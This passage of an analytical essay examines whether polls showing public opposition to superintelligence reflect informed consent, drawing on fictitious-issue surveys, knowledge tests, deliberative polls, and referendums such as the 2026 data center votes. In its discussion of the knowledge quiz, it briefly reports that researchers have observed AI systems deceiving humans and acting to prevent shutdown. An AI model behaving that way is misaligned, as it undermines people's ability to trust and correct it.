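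The same asymmetry applies to the standard of evidence. Campaigners have to show a stable majority because a passing mood is a poor basis for a law. But permission should require stronger evidence of stability than refusal, because a mistaken refusal can be corrected at the next vote. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a temporary majority favors building, and that development goes ahead the first time this happens. Over ten years, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though most people would have been opposed in most years. Sweden guards against temporary majorities by requiring parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Congress could similarly make permission to build a superintelligence depend on votes in two successive Congresses.

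## What respondents understand about AI

A lasting majority against superintelligence would still be weak evidence of refusal if its members did not know what they were opposing. Critics say that people cannot support or oppose what they do not understand. Few poll respondents have read any research on whether humans could control a system that outperforms them.

A critic who says the polls measure nothing has to show that respondents don't know what the questions refer to. The milder claim, that the polls deserve little weight, requires only that respondents lack facts that would change their minds.

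### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported in *Tide* magazine that 70% of the Americans he surveyed had an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had invented. He had offered four answers, such as that the act would be a good move for the United States, and none let respondents say they had never heard of it. Schuman and Presser later searched for records of the study, found none, and concluded that it was an anecdote.

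Later researchers found smaller but still substantial numbers of people giving opinions on fictitious or obscure issues. George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reports that 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion. In both studies the share fell to about one in ten when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion. After further experiments, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986) that people answer largely because the question and the interviewer press them to.

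Most of these people were not answering at random. Smith infers that many of them supported the Monetary Control Act, one of the obscure bills, because they favored programs to curb inflation and assumed from its name that it was one. The act actually dealt with bank regulation.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found the same habit in Britain. In August 2006, interviewers asked people about one of two fictitious bills, a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, and offered "neither support nor oppose" as a middle answer. Only 15% took a side on the first bill and 11% on the second. Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to favor the agricultural bill. They probably assumed it would help poor countries, a prominent subject in British politics at the time, and applied their existing political views to it.

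Superintelligence, like the Public Affairs Act, does not exist, but a pollster can explain what it means in a sentence, which was impossible for the Act. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports on a 2023 poll that asked Americans when they expected artificial general intelligence and superintelligence without defining either term, so some answers were probably about something respondents had imagined. FLI's respondents read a definition with examples. Unless they skipped it, they knew roughly what they were judging, so the strong version of the objection does not hold for that poll.

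Pressure to answer may still have inflated the result. Only about 4% of FLI's respondents fell outside the three groups that Bryson Gillette used to classify opinions on superhuman AI. Smith reports that the share saying "don't know" typically rises by 20 to 25 points when interviewers offer that answer. If a quarter of each group had said "don't know" instead, opposition to development now would have fallen to 48% of adults, which is no longer a majority but still four times the 12% who would have accepted it.

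### Labels for food that contains DNA

People can also misjudge a proposal they have read correctly. Gizmodo's *80% Of Americans Support Mandatory Labels On Foods Containing DNA. DNA!* describes an online survey by Oklahoma State University in which 80.44% of respondents supported such labels. Nearly all food contains DNA because it comes from living things, so the labels would give shoppers almost no useful information.

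The question's format probably explains part of the result. Indiana Public Media notes that it came at the end of a long list of policies, including mandatory labels on genetically engineered food, and that respondents could choose only "Support" or "Oppose". Many may have skimmed it and approved of labels in general. However, The Volokh Conspiracy's *New study confirms that 80 percent of Americans support labeling of foods* reports that economists Brandon McFadden and Jayson Lusk, who had helped write the first survey, found 80% support again in a later study.

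The DNA poll gives more reason to doubt polls than the fictitious laws do, because DNA is real and familiar and respondents still got it wrong. But their mistake is easy to correct, since most people would presumably stop wanting the label once they learned that a tomato contains DNA. Critics who compare the superintelligence polls with the DNA poll should be able to name a fact that would change respondents' minds in the same way.

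FLI's description claimed that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks. But Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected so quick a transition, even after reading the description, so that belief can't explain most of the opposition. Many answers would change if respondents learned that developers know how to keep a superintelligence under control, since 34% made safety their condition, but it is not established that developers know how to do this.

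### What people know about today's AI

Americans know quite a lot about the failures of chatbots. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. About three-quarters knew that AI can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and two-thirds rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. More than half had seen a convincing wrong answer. Only about 40% said they knew what it means to say that AI is "hallucinating", which means many had noticed the problem without learning the word for it.

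Respondents are less sure how independently AI can act. In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that systems such as ChatGPT can only do what humans tell them to do, a third disagreed, and a quarter took neither side. The statement is ambiguous, since a program that follows a person's instruction may take steps nobody asked for. But someone who takes it literally and agrees has little reason to fear losing control of AI, so this kind of misunderstanding would make people less worried.

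Respondents also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from Second Raven, reports an October 2025 survey of 500 American adults. Half agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

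The biggest difference was between people who considered only their own experience and the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs and surveillance.

| What respondents had in mind | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The interviews cannot establish that, because people who already disliked AI may have been quicker to mention its effects on society. The study does show that answers to a question about "AI" depend heavily on what respondents think the question covers. This seriously weakens the polls on the pace of AI, because one person may want to slow the development of chatbots and another the development of weapons. It affects questions about superintelligence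 less, because they describe a particular kind of system and its effects on everyone.

### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

If opposition to superintelligence came from ignorance, people who knew more about AI should oppose it less. The Future of Life Institute measured respondents' understanding by asking whether AI could already do various things, would be able to in a certain number of years, or never would. Bryson Gillette then divided respondents into three groups by number of correct answers.

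| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Would develop superhuman AI not yet or never | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Accept its development under present conditions | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Would develop expert-level AI not yet or never | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Call possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
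| Call abundance a good reason to develop superhuman AI | 71% | 67% | 54% |

Opposition rises with the score, and the 23-point gap between high and low scorers is far larger than chance would explain for groups of roughly 480 and 300 people. High scorers were also more impressed by some of the benefits, and 91% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. High scorers seem to see both larger benefits and larger risks, and to favor caution more firmly.

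Support for unrestricted development was highest among AI workers (52%) and people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert (46%). Zhang (2019) likewise found that Americans with experience in technology were more supportive of developing high-level machine intelligence.

The two measures differ because people are poor judges of how much they know. Among high scorers, 80% described their knowledge as basic or working, so at most 20% could have claimed more. Among low scorers, 72% claimed working knowledge or less, so up to 28% may have called themselves advanced or expert. Self-rated experts' forecasts also resembled those of low scorers. When asked how superhuman AI would turn out, 36% of self-rated experts expected that something would prevent it, compared with 31% of low scorers and 15% of high scorers.

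Researchers who ask about fictitious issues have found the same pattern. In the British study, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a nonexistent bill, while people who did well on a short political quiz were less likely to. According to UnHerd, Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green of Nuffield College, Oxford, asked people whether they had heard of new political parties, some of them invented, and found that close attention to politics did not guarantee accurate answers.

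Overclaiming is a poor explanation for the AI workers' answers, however, because they are identified by their job, and many must know more about the technology than a capabilities quiz can measure. They may have learned that current systems are less impressive than outsiders think. They also earn their living from AI, and people who fear it are less likely to take such jobs. Polls can't separate these explanations, and AI workers are a small part of a sample of 2,000, so the 52% has a wide margin of error.

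Critics can reasonably ask who wrote the test. Bryson Gillette was working for a campaign group and does not say who chose the questions. Just under half of respondents correctly answered that AI can deceive humans, and fewer correctly answered that it can act to prevent people from shutting it down. These answers are defensible, because researchers have observed both behaviors in experiments. But a person who assumes the worst about AI would get both questions right without knowing anything about it, so the score may partly measure fear.

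The test can't be measuring only fear, because it also asked whether AI can experience genuine emotions or successfully run a company, and a respondent who credited AI with every frightening ability would have got those questions wrong. FLI could settle much of the question by recalculating the scores without the deception and shutdown items and publishing the results for the new groups. If the gap between high and low scorers stayed near 23 points, the critics' suspicion would be much less plausible.

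### Simulating an informed public

High scorers differ from other people in more than knowledge. They are more often college-educated, have higher incomes, and include more men. Political scientists have a method for separating the effect of knowledge from such differences and estimating what the whole public would think if everyone were well informed. Larry Bartels applied it to American presidential elections in "Uninformed Votes" (1996), and Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy. It works as follows:

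1. A pollster gives respondents a test of factual knowledge and records their age, sex, education, income and other traits.
2. A researcher fits an equation that predicts each person's opinion from her score, her traits and the combinations of the two. The combinations matter because learning more may push a rich person and a poor person in opposite directions.
3. The researcher uses the equation to predict everyone's opinion again, leaving their traits unchanged but giving each person the highest score.
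4. The average of these predictions is the simulated informed opinion, and its distance from the actual result is the effect of missing information.

The model gives the probability that a person with knowledge *K* and traits *D* opposes superintelligence as *F*(*a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*). The function *F* keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researcher estimates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the data.

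An invented example shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose half of adults are under 55 and half are older, and that they answer like this:

| Age group | Share who are well informed | Opposition among the well informed | Opposition among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 55 and over | 50% | 80% | 70% |

Overall, 64% of respondents oppose superintelligence, compared with 72.5% of those who are well informed. This 8.5-point gap overstates the effect of knowledge, because well-informed respondents are disproportionately old and older people are more opposed anyway. If everyone became well informed and the age mix stayed the same, opposition would be 70%, the average of 60% among younger well-informed respondents and 80% among older ones. Knowledge therefore accounts for 6 points of the gap and age for the other 2.5.

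FLI's data may contain a similar distortion. People aged 55 or older make up 47% of the high scorers and 45% of those who say superhuman AI should not be developed yet, or ever. Bryson Gillette published the percentages for each group but no simulation, so the 72% is only a rough guide to what a better-informed public would think.

Bartels found that ignorance did not cancel out across millions of voters. He estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Althaus found that collective opinion on many policies would also shift if people knew more. These results suggest that uninformed answers are not harmless noise. They do not show that ignorance always creates the majority, and FLI's data suggest that it makes the majority against superintelligence smaller.

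Martin Gilens (2001) showed that politically knowledgeable people can still lack specific facts that would change their policy views. In an experiment, respondents he told that the crime rate had fallen were less likely to want more spending on prisons, and those he told how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid were less likely to want to cut it. These facts had the most influence on people who already knew a lot about politics. Similarly, someone who knows well what chatbots can do may not know a fact about safety research or Chinese AI policy that would change her view of a ban.

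The method also assumes that knowledge shapes opinion, but people's opinions may lead them to learn more about AI. In FLI's survey, 59% of high scorers often thought about the long-term impact of AI. Some of them probably learned about AI because it worried them, and teaching other people the same things would not make those people equally worried. Pollsters can avoid this problem by briefing a random sample of people and then asking for their opinions.

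The most important limit of simulating informed opinion is that a perfect score on FLI's test only shows knowledge of what AI could do in 2025. A researcher simulating opinion on taxes can at least describe what a fully informed person would know. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave, so no equation can predict what people would think if they knew. Researchers can use a simulation to test whether ignorance of today's AI explains the opposition, but not whether the opponents are right.

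### Voters who use shortcuts

People often make reasonable decisions about subjects they have never studied by following someone who has. Political scientists call the signals people rely on "cues", and the best-known study of them comes from a 1988 election in which California voters faced five long, technical and competing ballot measures on insurance reform. For "Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias" (1994), Arthur Lupia interviewed more than 300 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry favored voted much like well-informed voters. Those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

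Cues about superintelligence are easy to find. Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the techniques behind modern AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and some heads of AI companies want a slowdown. Warnings from developers are especially informative because a company does not normally gain by calling its product dangerous. A skeptic may answer that such warnings advertise the product's power and invite rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

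Cues help only if people follow sources that know the subject and share their interests. Bryson Gillette found that adults trusted university AI researchers most for guidance on AI safety, while one in five trusted nobody. Low scorers trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers, and technology companies were their first choice to decide whether and how to build expert-level AI. If the companies' interests differ from the public's, these respondents are following a bad cue that makes them more permissive.

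Lupia could also compare uninformed voters with informed ones who understood the insurance measures. No equivalent group exists for superintelligence, because the best-informed people disagree. In 2022, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists on catastrophic risk debate for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

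Experts, like the public, are uncertain how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If people had to know the likelihood for their opinions to count, everyone who says that development is safe enough to continue would be excluded too. But experts know much more than the public about how AI systems work and which safeguards are practical, so critics have a stronger case when they object that respondents cannot choose between specific regulations.

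### Facts and values

A person can also reject a risk without knowing its exact size. Someone unwilling to accept a 0.38% (1-in-260) chance of human extinction in return for new technology does not need to know whether the superforecasters or the specialists were right, because even the lower estimate is too high for her. Christiano's division of labor between citizens and experts leaves that judgment to citizens.

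Smith argues that a free-market conservative can oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is, because he opposes minimum wages in principle. But Smith adds that if this conservative objects only because an increase sounds like more government, he has an attitude toward government but none toward the minimum wage. The same goes for people who support a ban only because they dislike technology companies.

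Eom and colleagues asked the public how much of the future debate on AI policy should focus on science and how much on the public's values, and the average answer was 57% science and 42% values. That split is sensible for superintelligence, because whether a ban would work, how long safety research would take, and what other countries would do are factual questions. Uninformed respondents may support a policy that works against their own goals. The polls are better evidence that people find the risk of superintelligence unacceptable than that they have chosen the right law to prevent it.

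### Brennan's case for competence

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks ignorance should disqualify voters from more than the choice of means. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence, or because it dislikes him. Enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if he were guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes political decisions made by a generally incompetent group, or made incompetently or in bad faith. He thinks most electorates fail this standard and defends experiments with "epistocracy", in which knowledgeable citizens have more political power.

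Brennan's argument weakens the medical analogy. A patient may refuse an operation for bad reasons because the decision mainly affects her own body. A majority that bans superintelligence also forbids other people to build it, with prison as the penalty under the Sanders-Casar bill. The ban may also deny a cure to patients who would have accepted the risk. On his view, a majority that does not understand the subject has no right to impose such a ban on others.

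Brennan's principle also applies to AI developers. Suppose a company's executives decide to build a superintelligence that they cannot reliably control, while expecting to profit from it. Brennan writes about political power, which companies do not hold in the ordinary sense, but he demands competence because people should not have their lives and liberty at the mercy of bad decision-makers. That reason also covers a decision that might kill everyone. A developer that rejects the polls on Brennan's grounds would have to show that its own decision is competent and made in good faith, which is difficult when experts disagree.

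One of Brennan's proposals, "enlightened preference voting", would use the simulation method to make political decisions. Citizens vote, state their demographic traits and take a test of basic political knowledge. Officials then calculate what the public would have chosen if everyone had earned a perfect score, and carry out that choice. With FLI's test, the calculation would probably produce a larger majority against superintelligence than the actual vote. If officials instead gave extra votes to people who work in AI, the result would be far more permissive.

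Whoever writes the knowledge test has a great deal of power, and Brennan has suggested that randomly selected citizens could choose the questions. Estlund raises a more basic objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), that knowing more than others does not by itself entitle anyone to rule them, just as a doctor who knows what a stranger should eat has no right to choose the stranger's meals. The objection applies equally to AI researchers who want to proceed and those who want to stop.

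## Informed surveys, deliberative polls and actual votes

Researchers can inform people and then ask their views, instead of calculating what a better-informed public would think. Some pollsters put arguments from both sides into the questionnaire, and others bring a random sample together for hours or days of discussion. Voters in a referendum hear a whole campaign and know that their votes will count, which makes a vote much closer to an act of consent or refusal than a survey answer.

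### Surveys that put both sides first

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses what it calls a "public consultation survey". The questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took people about 20 minutes. For most proposals, the researchers used four steps:

1. Respondents read a short briefing on the subject and the proposal.
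2. They read arguments for and against it in turn, and rate how convincing each one is.
3. They rate the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) through 5 (just tolerable) to 10 (very acceptable).
4. They say whether they favor or oppose it.

Experts from each side of the debate check beforehand that the briefings are balanced and the arguments are the strongest in use.

In the summer of 2025, 79% of the 1,202 respondents favored requiring AI programs to pass a government test before anyone uses them for decisions about things like loans, jobs or medical coverage, compared with 81% in March 2024. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against testing convincing, while between 77% and 84% found each argument for it convincing.

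The proposal most like a ban on superintelligence was a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which fire without a human decision. A United Nations agency would inspect the weapons of member states. Sixty percent of respondents found convincing the argument that such weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage, while 81% found convincing the argument that fully independent weapons are too risky. After reading both arguments, 74% favored the treaty, including 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans, and 26% opposed it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that support was 81% the year before. If the earlier survey had a similar margin of error, the fall is larger than chance would usually produce.

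A large majority can still support a worldwide ban on one kind of AI, autonomous weapons, after hearing the objection that rivals will not comply. The AI Policy Institute found only 55% support for international safety standards when it raised a similar objection about China. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence would have a stronger case to put in the briefing than opponents of a weapons ban, because many people want the cures that a superintelligence might discover and few civilians want an autonomous weapon.

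The Maryland method has weaknesses. Respondents give no opinion before the briefing, so nobody can tell how far the arguments moved them. They also have no "not sure" option. Only 66% rated the treaty above "just tolerable", so at least 8 of the 74 percentage points of support came from people who rated it no higher than that. At least 41% found both the main argument for the treaty and the main argument against it convincing (81 + 60 − 100), which suggests some people agree with whatever they have just read. Fewer than 8% of the people invited took part.

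The larger problem is that the researchers did not ask about superintelligence. They told respondents that some experts fear highly capable, autonomous AI that humans could not control, that other experts think this fear is exaggerated, and that the survey would return to such concerns later. None of the 40 questions asked what government should do about these concerns.

In another balanced test, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote a poll with an economist who opposed California's SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of powerful AI models to take safety precautions. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of the state's voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When they considered arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents, so the supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26.

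### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* counts more than 150 of them in 50 countries. Organizers survey a random sample and give the participants a briefing that people with different views have checked. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the original questions again. Many organizers also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to see how much opinions would have changed anyway.

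Deliberation can greatly change the size of a majority. Between 1996 and 1998, electric utilities in Texas held eight deliberative polls about where the utilities' power should come from. On average, the share of participants willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several such events on AI. In one organized with Meta, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The lab's full report (2024) describes some substantial changes of opinion. People who did not use chatbots were much less willing to let them be offensive, and the views of users and non-users generally grew closer during the event.

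Two more deliberations followed in late 2025. In one, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and health care. In the other, held in November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial matters but were open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve each action before the agent completes it.

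In an earlier experiment with a control group, Fishkin and four colleagues found that people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after they learned about concrete uses, according to *Science and Technology* from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. This supports critics who expect an informed public to be more permissive, and it counts against inferring from the Future of Life Institute's high scorers that information always makes people more cautious. But the participants were judging limited systems under human supervision, and someone can support an algorithm that helps officials while opposing a machine that nobody could overrule.

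No deliberative poll appears to have asked a random sample whether to slow or forbid the development of superintelligence. The Stanford events covered products that companies sell and laws about those products. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped organize the November forum, and they had little reason to propose discussing whether they should stop.

The samples are also small. If the lab compared the final answers of its 202 national participants with those of the 273 people in the control group, a difference would have to exceed about 9 points to be clearly larger than chance. For the Colorado groups, it would have to exceed about 18 points.

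### Citizens' assemblies and the problem of mandate

Members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations instead of answering fixed questions. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines an assembly as a randomly selected group that reflects the wider population, and recommends a permanent one on AI for the United Kingdom. In November 2025, the technical university EPFL and the University of Geneva convened 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland, who produced 20 proposals about AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). An assembly like this answers part of Bourdieu's objection to polls, because the members decide which proposals are worth making.

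Random selection matters as much as discussion. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a five-week series of talks on AI among members of a peace group who signed up. Their conclusions are evidence only of what that group thinks, however carefully they deliberated.

Critics of deliberation worry that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. The risk is serious with superintelligence, because a briefing has to include an estimate of the danger. Specialists in catastrophic risk and superforecasters gave estimates of the chance of extinction that differed about eightfold, so printing only one group's estimate would push participants one way. Organizers could print both, or give half the participants a briefing written by supporters of development and the other half one written by opponents. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the choice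 of briefing would matter little.

A harder objection is that a small panel has no mandate. Nobody elected the 40 citizens in Switzerland. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that other citizens have no good reason to defer to such a panel, because they have not heard its discussions and might still disagree with it. A deliberative poll is evidence only of hypothetical consent or refusal.

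Governments can also ignore a panel. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens drafted measures against climate change. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected some of them and his government weakened others.

Ireland shows how a panel and a vote can work together. An assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. The government then called a referendum in 2018, and 66.4% of voters voted to repeal the ban. The assembly was a good guide to the public's view, but it was the voters who authorized the change.

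### Slaughterhouses in polls and at the ballot box

Polls on banning slaughterhouses are the best-known warning against trusting poll majorities for a radical prohibition. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, which supports ending animal farming, surveyed 1,094 American adults and reported that 47% supported a ban, excluding people with no opinion. Among all respondents, the share was 43%. In the same survey, 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice. The institute says it did not word many of its statements in reverse, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have raised the measured support for a ban.

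Researchers at Oklahoma State University doubted the result, repeated the question and again found 47% support. They then asked supporters whether they had known that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said they had not, and excluding them lowered support to 34%.

Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a fuller test from 2022. The researchers defined slaughterhouses and gave respondents the supporters' argument that killing animals is wrong and the opponents' argument that people have a right to affordable meat from humane producers. They also asked some respondents to explain their answers.

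| What people judged | Who answered | For a ban |
|---|---|---|
| "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" | 1,094 US adults, 2017 | 43% (47% of those with an opinion) |
| The same, leaving out people who said they had misunderstood | US adults, 2018 | 34% |
| A national ban, with a definition and both sides' arguments | 350 US adults, July 2022 | 20% |
| The same, with a request to explain the answer | 350 US adults, July 2022 | 8% |
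| The same, with a request to explain the answer | 2,698 US adults, August–September 2022 | 16% |
| A ban on new slaughterhouses in the city | Voters in Sioux Falls, November 2022 | 48% |
| A ban on all slaughterhouses in the city | Voters in Denver, November 2024 | 36% |

The two July groups were small, and the true figure for the first could be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The last poll is more reliable, and 68% of its respondents opposed the ban.

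Denver's Ordinance 309 would have closed Superior Farms, an employee-owned packing plant with 160 jobs, and banned any other slaughterhouse in the city, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Voters rejected it by 64.26% to 35.74% in an unofficial count of more than 307,000 ballots, according to Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*.

As a forecast of the Denver vote, the 47% was 11 points too high and Rethink Priorities' 16% was 20 points too low. Denver's voters are more liberal than the country as a whole, and they could have kept buying meat from plants elsewhere, whereas a national ban would have cut off the supply. The organizers in Sioux Falls, who objected to having a slaughterhouse in the city but said they supported slaughterhouses outside it, came close to winning. In these cases, support for a ban was higher when voters had less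 to give up.

One reason to expect opposition to superintelligence to hold up better than opposition to slaughterhouses is that most Americans eat meat. A slaughterhouse ban would take away something they enjoy now, while a superintelligence ban would take away only what the technology might provide later. Rethink Priorities' results fit this, since about half of its respondents still supported a pause on AI after reading the opposing view, compared with 16% for the slaughterhouse ban.

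Applying a discount from one subject to the other would be a mistake, though. If support for not building superhuman AI fell by the same proportion as support for the slaughterhouse ban did between the 2017 survey and Rethink Priorities' large poll, the Future of Life Institute's 64% would become about 23%. If it fell only as much as support for the ban did between the 2017 survey and the Denver vote, about 61% of people with a clear opinion would still be against building it. That range is too wide to be useful, so pollsters would have to test the question about superhuman AI directly.

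### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is a closer historical parallel, because it concerned a danger to everyone and needed a rival state's cooperation. Campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement each could verify. In 1982, polls commonly found about seven in ten Americans in favor. Support fell below half when CBS News and *The New York Times* asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union would end up stronger or that either side could cheat undetected.

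That autumn, ten states and several dozen cities and counties voted on resolutions supporting a freeze. Every state except Arizona approved them. About 60% of all the votes were in favor, though in California the margin was just 52% to 48%. Support was about ten points lower than in the polls, but a majority still voted in favor after a campaign in which opponents could make their case.

Unlike survey respondents, people who voted on the nuclear freeze resolutions knew they were addressing their answer to the government. But the resolutions were only advice, since the president conducts negotiations with other countries. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 to 149, and the Senate rejected one later that year. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, carried 49 states in 1984. He signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and historians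 disagree about how much credit the freeze campaign deserves. A majority on superintelligence could likewise win votes in many states and still leave a president free to refuse.

### The data center votes of 2026

The November 2026 votes on data centers were binding in many places, and the majorities were larger than those for the freeze. According to Mills, voters in 41 contests approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the measure rejected there would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, so its defeat is weak evidence of support for data centers.

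Trackers' totals differ because they counted at different times and included different measures. Engadget gives 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) gives 47, with two results still open. Both found only one place that voted the other way.

WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports that eleven proposed bans in Ohio passed with an average of about 73% of the vote. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, had approved a ban by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

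Polls understated the result here. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an October survey in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions. Part of the reason is that the towns that voted are not typical of the state. A measure usually reaches the ballot where residents are angry enough to organize, and its opponents do not always campaign. In Monterey Park, Governing notes, the developer withdrew three months before the vote and nobody formally opposed the ban. Supporters of a national ban on superintelligence could not expect so little opposition, since networks such as Leading the Future have large sums to spend.

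The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most restrictions on AI, warns against reading too much into the total. It notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, that they ranged from bans to rules on approval and zoning, and that AI was not a defining issue for many voters. Cato accepts that local communities should make these decisions, even when they reject data centers, but objects to Senator Sanders using the results to argue for a national ban. Its factual points are right, and the 21 victories in Ohio were partly the work of one well-organized movement.

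The votes are even weaker evidence about superintelligence. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the reasons residents gave, including electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about the projects. Angela Huffman, the president of Farm Action, opposed a project in Upper Sandusky, where nearly 77% voted for a ban, but she said she does not oppose AI in general.

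The votes do show that people will use binding ballots to refuse the AI industry something specific, even when business groups warn of lost jobs and revenue. Some voters also limited what their own representatives can do. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that bans the most water-intensive data centers for ten years and that only another public vote can reverse.

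It is also much harder to hold a vote than a poll. The group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide vote in 2027 on banning large data centers. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that its organizers had collected around 150,000 signatures since April. They will probably need more than 459,000, because the requirement is 10% of the votes in the last election for governor. A question that gets enough signatures is one that part of the public cares about, which may not be true of a pollster's question.

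No city, state or country appears to have voted on superintelligence itself. Cato judged the data center measures the closest AI came to being on the ballot in November. A national vote would be easiest to arrange in Switzerland, where 100,000 citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment.

### What would count as strong public buy-in

The record of polls and votes suggests how to test for the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

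The question should ask for permission, because buy-in is a form of consent. It could ask whether the law should allow companies to build AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, under stated safety conditions that independent scientists agree developers have met. Rugg's experiment on speeches shows that voters who decline to forbid something have not thereby allowed it. The question should also separate a pause from a permanent ban, which the Data for Progress question did not do, because voters may support one but not the other. On the same day in 1990, Swiss voters accepted a ten-year halt to new nuclear power plants, with 54.5% in favor, and rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power, which 47% supported.

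No institution can poll or represent everyone at risk. A workable substitute would be a vote, by referendum or in the legislature, in each country where companies are trying to build superintelligence, together with surveys elsewhere to check that most people there are not opposed. Within a country, support should not come from only one party or region. Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of both cantons and voters for a similar reason. American pollsters could check whether support is this broad. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports 2026 surveys of between 600 and 2,016 people in each of 11 competitive states.

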